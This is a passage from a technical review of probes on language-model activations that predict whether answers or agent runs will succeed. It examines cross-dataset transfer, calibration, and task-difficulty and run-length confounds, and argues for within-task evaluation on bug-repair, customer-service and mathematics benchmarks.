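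A probe can score low on a new dataset even when the success direction hasn't reversed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another single-turn dataset. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The paper's explanation is that the signal is present in HaluEval but points in a different direction. The 0.99 does show that the signal is present, but the two probes' directions were almost at right angles (absolute cosine 0.08), not opposite (cosine −1). The transferred probe seems to have picked up some other difference between right and wrong answers in HaluEval.

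*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a probe for conflicts between what a model remembers and what the text in front of it says. After transfer, the probe scored 0.22 at one layer and 0.18 at another, but random directions produced scores in the same range at those layers. If the two classes in the target differ strongly in some respect, almost any fixed direction will partly line up with that difference, which can raise or lower its score. Whether the transferred probe scores high or low, the experimenter should therefore score many random directions and check whether the probe's score falls outside their range. One shuffled-label probe isn't enough for this comparison.

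### Ranking can transfer when probabilities do not

Suppose four runs in the source environment get the scores z on the left below, and four similar runs in the target environment each score 3 lower.

| Run | z in source | p in source | z in target | p in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2.0 | 0.88 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Success | 1.0 | 0.73 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Failure | −0.5 | 0.38 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
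| Failure | −1.5 | 0.18 | −4.5 | 0.01 |

While the AUROC is 1.0 in both environments, a monitor that stops every run with p below 0.5 stops only the two failures in the source but all four runs in the target. A shift like this appears whenever the average activation differs between environments along the success direction. If the averages differ by a vector d, every z moves by w·d. Adding 3 to b would fix the probe, but finding that number requires some labelled target runs or a good estimate of the target's success rate.

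*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes that read a question and predict whether the model will answer it correctly. Probes trained on English could still rank questions in other languages, but their probabilities were much worse than those of probes trained in each language. Spreading the same number of training examples over several languages reduced the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), from 0.171 to 0.154. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also found that ranking and calibration do not always change together when the dataset or task shifts.

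A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold, so accuracy can collapse even when the probe still ranks examples well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common class. Across three datasets, the share of this margin that remained after transfer was 81% for a Llama model's probes, −14% for a Qwen model's and −54% for a Gemma model's. The negative figures mean that the transferred probes did worse on average than the constant guess. The accuracy of Gemma's probes dropped sharply in the two transfers to the PopQA dataset. The probes may have lost the signal there, or the threshold may have been in the wrong place, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

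### A worked case of graded shift

Published results on whether probes transfer conflict, partly because the papers test different things. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of the earlier work they surveyed tested only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. They also trained over 2,000 probes under shifts of several sizes. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered questions and wrote summaries in a single turn, so the results are not evidence about agents.

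The main probe was a small neural network that read the activations averaged over all the tokens of an answer. A linear probe trained by gradient descent did about as well under shift, while linear probes fitted with an exact formula did worse. Every probe had 1,800 training examples. For a question-answering target such as TriviaQA, they came from one of five places:

- TriviaQA itself, which gives the native probe
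- nine other datasets, both questions and summaries, with 200 examples each
- one other question-answering dataset, about medicine
- three summarisation datasets
- one summarisation dataset

Most of the scoring used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. Because it gives grades between 0 and 1 instead of two classes, Stacey and colleagues replaced AUROC with the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. To compute it, one discards the answers in order, starting with those the probe trusts least, and tracks the average correctness of the answers that remain. Take two right answers and two wrong ones, and suppose the probe discards them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The average starts at 0.500 and then becomes 0.667, 0.500 and 1.000, with a mean of 0.667. A perfect order would give 0.792 and a random order 0.500, so

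PRR = (0.667 − 0.500) / (0.792 − 0.500) = 0.57

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and guessing has a PRR of 0, so the share of signal kept is the transferred PRR divided by the native PRR. The table gives both PRRs for Llama, averaged over three test sets of short answers and three of long ones. GPT-5, rather than AlignScore, graded the test answers for the fourth column.

| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, final layer | Short answers, middle layer, GPT-5 grades | Long answers, middle layer |
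|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 (73%) | 0.26 (48%) | 0.55 (81%) | 0.03 (9%) |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 (41%) | −0.12 | 0.31 (46%) | 0.07 (22%) |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 (56%) | −0.14 | 0.48 (71%) | 0.12 (38%) |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 (51%) | 0.18 (33%) | 0.45 (66%) | 0.04 (12%) |

Every shift lowers performance a lot, but the drop doesn't grow steadily with distance. For short answers, training on one medical question-answering dataset worked less well than training on three sets of summaries. The medical probe's average also combines very different results, with a PRR of 0.46 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on CoQA, another question-answering dataset. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including the variety of the data, the length of the answers and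 the subject.

The baseline, which needs no training, was the probability Llama assigned to its own answer. For short answers, it had a PRR of 0.57, higher than the probe's in all four shifted settings. For long answers, it was useless, with a PRR of −0.01.

The choice of layer matters much more after transfer than before it. Across six models, the middle layer beat the last by 0.59 to 0.55 with native training, but by 0.20 to 0.05 when the training data came from a different task. One of the six, Qwen-2.5-3B, did better at later layers. Source data alone may therefore be a poor guide to which layer will transfer. Choosing the layer on the target would break the zero-shot rule, so a careful experimenter would choose it on a third environment. Averaging over the answer's tokens instead of reading only the last one also helped more after transfer, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 with native training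 and 0.20 against 0.08 with training on a different task. Agent probes that read one token per action may therefore lose more under shift than they would with averaging.

The negative scores in the table are weak evidence because the main results come from a single random seed. In one test on a final-layer probe, the PRR was −0.33 with one seed but averaged −0.02 over five.

A probe's transfer score also depends on how answers are graded. With several datasets from a different task, the same short-answer probes keep 56% of their native score if AlignScore grades the test answers and 71% if GPT-5 does. The gap is larger for long answers. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, a native probe trained on GPT-5's grades had a PRR of 0.69 when GPT-5 also graded the test, and −0.08 when AlignScore did. Changing the grader can therefore make the same probe look good or useless even when the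 dataset stays the same. Agent environments have their own success tests, so moving a probe between them usually changes the grader along with the task.

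## Task difficulty and run length as rival explanations

A probe can predict failure without detecting anything about how a run is going. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a probe that gives a low score to every attempt at a hard task will rank most failures below most successes. In many environments, failed runs are also longer than successful ones, so a probe that only measures the length of the text so far will also predict failure. Either signal could transfer to a new environment and be mistaken for a shared representation of success.

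### Two kinds of pair

AUROC compares pairs of successful and failed runs, some from the same task and others from different tasks. Knowing how hard each task is can help tell the success from the failure only when the two runs come from different tasks.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's success rate, either 0.9 or 0.1. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs, each with one success and one failure.

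| Pair | Number of pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy task, failure on the hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Success on the hard task, failure on the easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Both runs from the same task | 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 | 9 (all ties) |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task the AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

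The general formula comes from the same count. Let w be the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. If a score orders a fraction A_within of those pairs correctly, and a fraction A_cross of the others, then

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

In the example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. (When a dataset contains several models, "same task" here means the same task attempted by the same model.)

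If one model attempts every task equally often, w is at most 1 divided by the number of tasks, or 0.002 for 500 tasks. Raising A_within from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 while A_cross stayed the same would then add at most 0.001 to the pooled score. A probe that really detected failing runs would usually improve A_cross too, so pooled AUROC does respond to that signal. But we can't tell from the pooled score alone whether a good result came from that signal or from task difficulty.

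*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same formula for models that solve mathematics problems in a single turn. Many of those experiments use one attempt per problem, so w is 0 and A_within can't be measured.

### What difficulty alone can score

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected datasets in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The last two rows are the runs Silva and colleagues recorded for their own probes.

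| Source of the runs | Models | Runs | Tasks | Model–task pairs with both outcomes | Same-task share of pairs (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (bug repair) | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (bug repair) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
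| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | at most 0.068% |

They then built a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by how often the same model failed at the same task in its other attempts. The oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs, at the top of the range reported for published failure predictors, and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. For the within-task score, they used the task's plain average failure rate, which is the same for every attempt, so the result is necessarily 0.500.

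The oracle uses the outcomes of other attempts, which are not available to a probe. A more realistic predictor, which used only the text of the bug report and the name of the repository, had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Other task features predict success better. On LiveClawBench, the domain and difficulty tier that the benchmark's makers assigned to each task gave 0.826, which was 0.134 higher than a predictor based on the agent's behaviour. An earlier predictor, cited in the same paper, reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only properties of the task. Difficulty could therefore account for most published scores, but testing whether it accounts for a particular probe's score requires comparing attempts at the same task.

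The problem also occurs outside coding. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent setup from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, the oracle's median pooled AUROC was 0.855, even though its predictions were usually based on only about three other attempts.

### Probes compared within a task

To test probes directly, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the SWE-bench Verified runs and recorded the model's activations after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns. They took the activations at the last token the agent had written, from four depths in the network. They then trained linear probes on some tasks and tested them on others.

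Within tasks, the probes were barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination of turn and layer, for Qwen, was statistically significant, with an AUROC of 0.551. Adding a feature that encoded the outcome raised the AUROC to 1.000, so the method could detect a signal when there was one. Linear classifiers could also identify the repository almost perfectly from the activations, and linear fits explained up to 98% of the variation in run length.

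The length baseline, which uses only token position and turn count, was a better pooled predictor than the best probe on the Laguna runs at every checkpoint, by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029. Its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. At a fixed turn, the amount of text so far depends largely on the length of the bug report and of the files the agent has opened, so length is probably another measure of the task.

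The standard error on the Laguna runs was 0.0193. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from chance for a test to detect it 80% of the time, so the smallest within-task AUROC this test could detect at that rate was 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.0193 = 0.554. The test could easily have missed a true value of 0.53, but not one of 0.65.

The result also does not rule out an early signal in the activations. The probes read only one token per checkpoint, and the experimenters left out Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory. This exclusion reduced the number of tasks with both successful and failed runs from 203 to 142. Silva and colleagues put the median run at about 36,000 tokens, so the exclusion probably removed many of the longer runs.

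### Run length can mislead in both directions

Difficulty and length are hard to separate because agents work longer on hard tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, those that solved it took about 10% more steps on average. This second comparison varies the agent as well as the outcome, so the difference may arise because capable agents persist for longer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues hold both the agent and the task fixed, and find that early length does not predict the outcome.

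Experimenters can also accidentally leak a run's final length into a test. If they probe every run when it is 25% complete, they probe a 20-turn run at turn 5 and an 80-turn run at turn 20. The turn number is then enough to predict the run's final length, which nobody could know while the run was still going.

This look-ahead leakage can be large. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, a published monitor that turns an agent's actions into a sequence of states, and matched its pooled result on SWE-agent runs (0.806 against the published 0.799). The monitor's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of the run visible. Final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the apparent early signal came from information about the future. Checkpoints therefore have to be set at a fixed number of turns or tokens rather than a percentage of the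 run.

Comparisons at later fixed checkpoints leave out short runs, which have already ended. Showing that a signal grows therefore requires measuring it on the same runs at every checkpoint.

### Signal appears later, and more for weaker agents

In a fixed set of 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, a behaviour-based predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. It was 0.653 among all runs still going after 20 turns. Training the predictor to rank runs of the same task helped only a little early on, giving 0.547 after five turns.

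The rise didn't occur on SWE-rebench, which used a stronger model. Within-task AUROC there stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that stronger agents fail in less visible ways. On the SWE-agent runs, the ten-turn score was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, capability and within-task AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, but each model's figure is very noisy because the dataset has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. If the trend is real, experiments with small open-weight models will tend to overstate how well probes would work on stronger agents.

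*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar delay for agents that search for information over many steps. The agents' confidence, whether stated or computed, differed between correct and incorrect runs mostly at the end. In the final step, confidence was 15 percentage points above its earlier average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones.

A weak signal might still be useful if little is lost by stopping a bad run. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks were solved. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. In a separate test on the Laguna runs, adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns lowered the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks,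 which is within the noise.

They also simulated monitors of different quality. On the Laguna runs, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million, probably because a small budget already goes mostly to easy tasks, which leaves few failing runs to stop. These thresholds apply to an operator who can choose which tasks to attempt. An operator who has to attempt every task and only wants to waste fewer tokens could benefit from a worse monitor.

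### The same test in mathematics

Bulut ran two tests on single-turn mathematics, where difficulty is easier to control. The first used two small models and problems from the MATH benchmark. The baseline used each problem's official difficulty level, its topic, a few counts from its text and which model was answering. Bulut added 15 summary statistics from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions and how quickly its activations changed. Bulut fixed the whole analysis in advance and ran it once on held-out problems.

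The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.026 ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test did not detect a signal but did little to rule one out. The test covered 33 runs of 17 problems and used summaries of the activations, not a probe on the full vectors.

The other test is much more informative. Joey David had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that reads a reasoning model's activations after four generated tokens. Bulut rebuilt this probe using a public collection of 128 problems, each with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The rebuilt probe scored 0.849 when Bulut pooled eight attempts from every problem. Bulut then took all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with the most mixed outcomes and compared only attempts at the same problem. On this comparison the probe scored 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527.

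It stayed near chance at all ten checkpoints up to 512 tokens, while the pooled score fell quickly, to 0.68 after 8 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut attributes this fall to information about the question, which is still present in the first few activations but fades as the model writes. If so, the published result would mostly measure the question.

A probe trained on pooled data might miss a run-level signal because difficulty dominates its training. Bulut therefore also subtracted each problem's average activation before training, which removes what all attempts at a problem share. The within-problem score was still at chance after 4 tokens, but it reached 0.556 after 32 and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. This check, which Bulut added after seeing the main results, shows that there is a small run-level signal.

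With a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, the early signal was strongest in three, where AUROCs were 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. Those three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes gave an answer without working it out. So even this clear run-level signal partly reflected length.

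### When each task gets its own classifier

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, report within-task scores of up to 0.95, which seem to contradict the results above. They tested three models on tasks from tau2-bench, the function-calling benchmark BFCLv3 and AgentClinic, where the agent interviews a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis. They ran each model 50 times on each task and kept only tasks with both successes and failures.

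Their classifiers took as input a text encoder's vectors for each action and each reply from the environment, not the agent's activations. A separate classifier for each task was trained on about 33 of its runs. On the remaining runs, the best classifier for each pairing of benchmark and model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95. Task difficulty can't explain these scores, because every comparison is between runs of the same task.

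But the classifiers had access to complete runs and to labelled examples of the same task. In tau2-bench, success depends largely on whether the agent makes the right changes to a database, and the record of its actions shows those changes. A classifier with 33 labelled runs could learn, for example, that the agent refunded a particular order in the successful ones. It would then be comparing runs with an inferred answer that would not apply to another customer's request.

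The AgentClinic results fit this reading. The classifiers there did not see the final diagnosis, and they scored lower, at 0.77 to 0.85. When Gill and colleagues had the models repeat only the last turn of a run ten times, 17% to 34% of the runs gave a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, so the outcome of those runs wasn't settled until the final turn.

Precog-RM is a small transformer trained to find out what carries over between tasks. It places successful and failed runs of the same task far apart. It needs no further training for a new task, but it does need labelled runs to compare against, usually four successes and four failures. It worked well on new tasks and also worked on models missing from its training data. For those models, its average AUROC was 0.835 after training on the two other models, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included the model being tested.

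New benchmarks were a different matter:

| Precog-RM trained on | Tested on tau2-bench | Tested on BFCLv3 | Tested on AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| AgentClinic | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

In every transfer to an unseen benchmark, the trained network did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same labelled examples. What it had learned about success in customer service made it worse at judging diagnoses. This counts against a universal signal of success, but the evidence comes only from the text of runs, and activations might contain something more general.

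A version for unfinished runs worked moderately well on two benchmarks. At a strict confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of tau2-bench runs early and predicted 84% of those correctly, which saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% of runs and predicted 90% of those correctly. These accuracies pool tasks with very different success rates, so they are not equivalent to a within-task AUROC. On AgentClinic, the predictions were near chance.

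Run-level signal exists, and much of it seems specific to the task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports this. It compares an agent's tool calls with those shared by successful runs of the same task, and finds that runs straying from this shared path are more likely to fail. The path has to be worked out separately for each task.

The scores above 0.9 come from combining the whole run with labelled attempts at the same task, and neither has been enough alone. Bulut's separate probes for each problem were trained on up to 256 attempts, but their average AUROC over the first 512 tokens was only between 0.48 and 0.56. On complete runs from SWE-bench Verified, a single behavioural predictor for all tasks had a within-task AUROC of 0.656. The benchmarks and models also differ between these experiments, so it's unclear how much each factor contributes. Ten attempts per task are too few to fit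 a separate probe on thousands of activations, and nobody seems to have tested separate probes for each task late in agent runs.

### How the early-prediction claims hold up

The clearest conflict is with Ruan and colleagues, whose probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one action in TextCraft. They split the data by task, which prevents the probe from memorising tasks, but it can still learn what hard tasks have in common. AUROC is calculated by comparing successful runs with failed ones, and with 100 tasks and eight attempts at each, at most 1% of those pairs are runs of the same task. Ruan and colleagues also found that behavioural features were nearly useless in the first round, when activations already worked well. This would be expected if the probe were detecting difficulty, since the behavioural features contain almost nothing about the task's content.

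The two findings may still be compatible. TextCraft runs are short, so one action is a large part of the run, and they use small models, in which run-level signal seems strongest. A within-task test on the recorded runs could settle the question. If 40 of the 100 tasks had four successes and four failures each, the test could detect an AUROC of about 0.60. Stopping a run on a nearly impossible task saves tokens either way, but if difficulty is the whole explanation, the operator could save more by not starting the run.

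Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, stop benchmark runs early and report saving 13% to 26% of steps at 89% to 97% accuracy. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the released system on SWE-rebench, it had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 after five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Task difficulty is useful for EarlyEval's purpose, which is to estimate an agent's benchmark score using fewer steps, but the system's accuracy is poor evidence that it detects runs going wrong.

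*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for run-level signal. Its monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved 20.4% of tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps, so it detects more than run length. It raises no alarm during the first 20 steps, which is consistent with a signal that appears late.

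Their test still pools 100 different tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues restarted every stopped run from scratch, at a looser threshold, the share of tasks solved rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Among the runs that the monitor had rightly stopped, only about a fifth succeeded on the new attempt. Many more should have succeeded if the original runs had failed through bad luck, so difficulty seems to matter a lot.

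In single-turn reasoning, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 for a probe on the first step and describes the model as "knowing" that its reasoning will fail. The probe does better than a classifier that reads the text of that step, but this comparison doesn't control for question difficulty. Bulut notes that the paper's within-problem analysis covers only probes on the full reasoning.

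Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for task difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question, and found an early signal of success. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its layers four times for each token and was solving logic puzzles. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, ranked the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 such pairs. Across questions, the same probe scored 0.683, almost the same as a baseline of token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle (0.681), so the pooled comparison alone would have hidden the signal.

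Much of that signal was about how soon an attempt would answer. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong attempt would answer sooner, and 52% otherwise. A simple word-based classifier did equally well at comparing attempts at the same question, so the information was also in the text. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

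Probes can more easily distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task once the model has finished. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and tested how well a correctness probe ranked right answers above wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, the probe performed well above chance, but always worse than it did across all questions together. Ranking answers by how often the model gave them worked about as well as the probe.

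### Why transfer tests need repeated runs

A probe trained on bug repair may learn a direction that reflects how hard the task is for the model. If the same direction reflects difficulty in shopping, the probe could have a pooled AUROC of 0.75 there and a within-task AUROC of 0.50. This would mean the model represents difficulty similarly in both environments. An operator could use the probe to decide which requests to send to a stronger model, but it would not help them decide whether to stop a particular run.

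Length may transfer less reliably. Failed bug repairs tend to be long, but the wrong attempts finished sooner in Bulut's two clearest problems and in most of Kirin's pairs. A direction that mostly measured length could therefore score below 0.5 when transferred between these tasks, even if the model had a general signal of success elsewhere in its activations.

The way to separate these cases is to run the same agent several times on each target task and report the within-task AUROC next to the pooled one. This takes many runs. For a score with no run-level information, the standard deviation of the within-task AUROC is

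√(Σ P·N·(P + N + 1) / 12) / Σ P·N

where P and N are the numbers of failed and successful runs of each task, and the sums run over all tasks with both outcomes. With 100 such tasks, each with five successes and five failures, the standard deviation is 0.019 and the smallest detectable AUROC is about 0.554. If each task instead had nine successes and one failure, the smallest detectable AUROC would be 0.589. Only 35% to 41% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Verified runs had both outcomes, so an experimenter would need to run roughly 250 to 290 tasks ten times each to get 100 usable ones.

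Experimenters can also remove the effect of task difficulty during training by subtracting each source task's average activation before fitting the probe, as Bulut did. The probe can then learn only from differences between attempts at the same task. A within-task score in the target environment doesn't need this correction, because subtracting the average would shift all runs of a task equally. An operator who wants one stopping threshold for all tasks would still have to subtract it.

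The native probe must also pass the within-task test, because a near-chance score from the transferred probe is weak evidence of failed transfer if the native probe scores near chance too. The test is more likely to have a signal to detect if it uses readings from later in the run and from agents that often fail.

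## Transfer between similar agent environments

Very few experiments train an agent probe on one named benchmark and test it on another. In the main one, the probe keeps most of its signal between two bug-repair benchmarks, although it's unclear how much of that signal concerns the quality of the code. Other experiments vary the type of task, the batch of runs or how the experimenters produce the training examples, all within a single environment.

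### From one bug-repair benchmark to another

Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 on all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with up to ten runs per task. Both models used the same scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to the environment and returns the output. The runs contain 79,480 edits, with a median of two per run. The labels record whether the code is well-formed (parses or compiles), fully correct (passes the benchmark's tests), partly correct (fails fewer tests than at the start) or shows a regression (fails a test it used to pass).

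They trained a linear probe for each combination of property, model, benchmark and layer, then applied it unchanged to the other benchmark. The table gives the best AUROC among the five layers they examined. The percentages give the transferred probe's above-chance AUROC as a share of the native probe's.

| Property | Model | Native on Pro | Verified to Pro | Native on Verified | Pro to Verified |
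|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.767 (80%) | 0.828 | 0.781 (86%) |
| Fully correct | Laguna | 0.732 | 0.645 (63%) | 0.727 | 0.669 (74%) |
| Partly correct | Qwen | 0.841 | 0.776 (81%) | 0.808 | 0.771 (88%) |
| Partly correct | Laguna | 0.722 | 0.648 (67%) | 0.708 | 0.615 (55%) |
| Regression | Qwen | 0.792 | 0.750 (86%) | 0.721 | 0.667 (76%) |
| Regression | Laguna | 0.745 | 0.626 (51%) | 0.678 | 0.620 (67%) |
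| Well-formed | Qwen | 0.737 | 0.564 (27%) | 0.587 | 0.531 (36%) |
| Well-formed | Laguna | 0.779 | 0.532 (11%) | 0.571 | 0.553 (75%) |

On the two measures of correctness, transferred probes score 0.63 to 0.78 in the paper's summary, although its detailed results go as low as 0.615. Native probes score 0.71 to 0.84. With the same benchmarks, scaffold and training method, Qwen's correctness probes keep 80% to 88% of their signal when transferred, while Laguna's keep 55% to 74%. A result from one model is therefore a poor guide to how well probes transfer between two benchmarks in general.

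Choosing the best of five layers after transfer inflates the results only slightly. Excluding the well-formedness probes, choosing the layer from source data alone would lower each transferred score by less than 0.03. A bad choice of layer would lower scores much more. For regressions in Laguna's runs on Pro, probes trained on Pro do equally well at layers 11 and 21 (0.736 and 0.737), but probes trained on Verified score 0.500 at layer 11 and 0.626 at layer 21. The information is therefore present at layer 11 on Pro, but the direction learned on Verified does not capture it.

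### Why the well-formedness probe did not transfer

On Verified, more than 92% of the well-formedness labels are positive, compared with only 52% to 57% on Pro. The Verified share is so high because both models nearly always write Python that parses there. Silva and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to this mismatch, which explains part of the result. A probe trained on Verified has few examples of broken code, and even the native probes there reach an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.59. (The 75% in the last row of the table is 0.053 out of a native advantage of 0.071.) But a rare class does not in itself lower AUROC, and the Pro probes, which had plenty of examples of both classes, still scored only 0.53 to 0.55 on Verified.

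The scores by layer suggest that the well-formedness probes on Pro learned to detect the programming language instead. Probes for full correctness are weak at layer 1 and improve towards the middle of the network, but the layer 1 probe for well-formedness on Pro reaches 0.76 for Laguna and 0.73 for Qwen, within 0.02 of the best layer. After one layer, a vector mostly reflects the current token and its neighbours, which may be enough to tell TypeScript from Python but is hardly enough to tell whether a whole repository compiles.

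If code in some of Pro's languages fails the check more often, a probe can do well on Pro by detecting the language or the repository. That wouldn't help on Verified, where all the code is Python. Capable models also probably don't leave nearly half of their code unable to compile, so some of Pro's repositories may fail the check whatever the agent does. Scoring the Pro probe separately for each language and repository would test this explanation.

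### What the other probes may be detecting

Silva and colleagues take the successful transfers as confirmation that their probes extract real information about the code. But a probe that detected only whether the agent had made its first edit could also transfer, because three of the four labels are always negative before that edit.

An invented example shows how well such a probe could score. Suppose that 40 out of 100 positions in a set of runs come before the first edit and 60 come after it, and that the code passes the tests at 36 of those 60. The 36 passing and 64 failing positions make 2,304 pairs. A flag that records only whether an edit has happened orders 36 × 40 = 1,440 pairs correctly and ties on the other 864, so its AUROC is

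(1,440 + 432) / 2,304 = 0.81

If 12 of the 60 later positions contain a regression, the same flag predicts regressions with an AUROC of 0.73. The flag contains no information about code quality, but it would predict both success and regressions about as well as the published probes do.

The flag may score lower with the real proportions. Whatever its score, it would transfer well, because in both benchmarks the code fails its tests before the first edit, and the shared scaffold makes edits look the same. Other cues could also transfer. For example, agents often run tests themselves, so the model's context may already include passing results. The correctness signal is stronger in the middle of the network than at layer 1, but this doesn't rule out such cues, because a record of what the agent has done so far would probably be stronger there too.

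Task difficulty could also explain these AUROCs, since they pool all tasks. On the same Verified runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no within-task signal in the first ten turns. This doesn't contradict the results of Silva and colleagues, whose probes predict the current state of the code at any point in a run, whereas the probes on early turns predicted the final outcome.

Silva and colleagues compare their probes only with probes trained on shuffled labels, which a flag for whether the code has been edited would easily beat. The recorded runs are public, so a stricter test is possible. It would use only positions after the first edit and compare passing and failing versions of the code for the same task. It would also include a baseline that uses the step number and the number of edits, fitted on one benchmark and tested on the other, as the probe is. If the transferred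 probe clearly beat that baseline, the case for a shared representation of correctness would be much stronger.

### Predicting edits before they happen

The same study makes a more surprising claim, that activations predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent makes them. Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each distance k, from 0 to 50 steps, to predict what state the code would be in k steps later. They left out the last 50 steps of every run so that all distances used the same positions, which restricted the test to the 12,183 runs with at least 50 steps. For full correctness in Laguna's runs, the AUROC fell as follows:

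| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

These scores are weak evidence of foresight, because a label doesn't change until the next edit. With a median of 52 steps and only two edits per run, the label ten steps ahead is usually the same as the current one. A probe that detected only the current state would therefore also predict the future state, but less accurately as k grows, much as the table shows.

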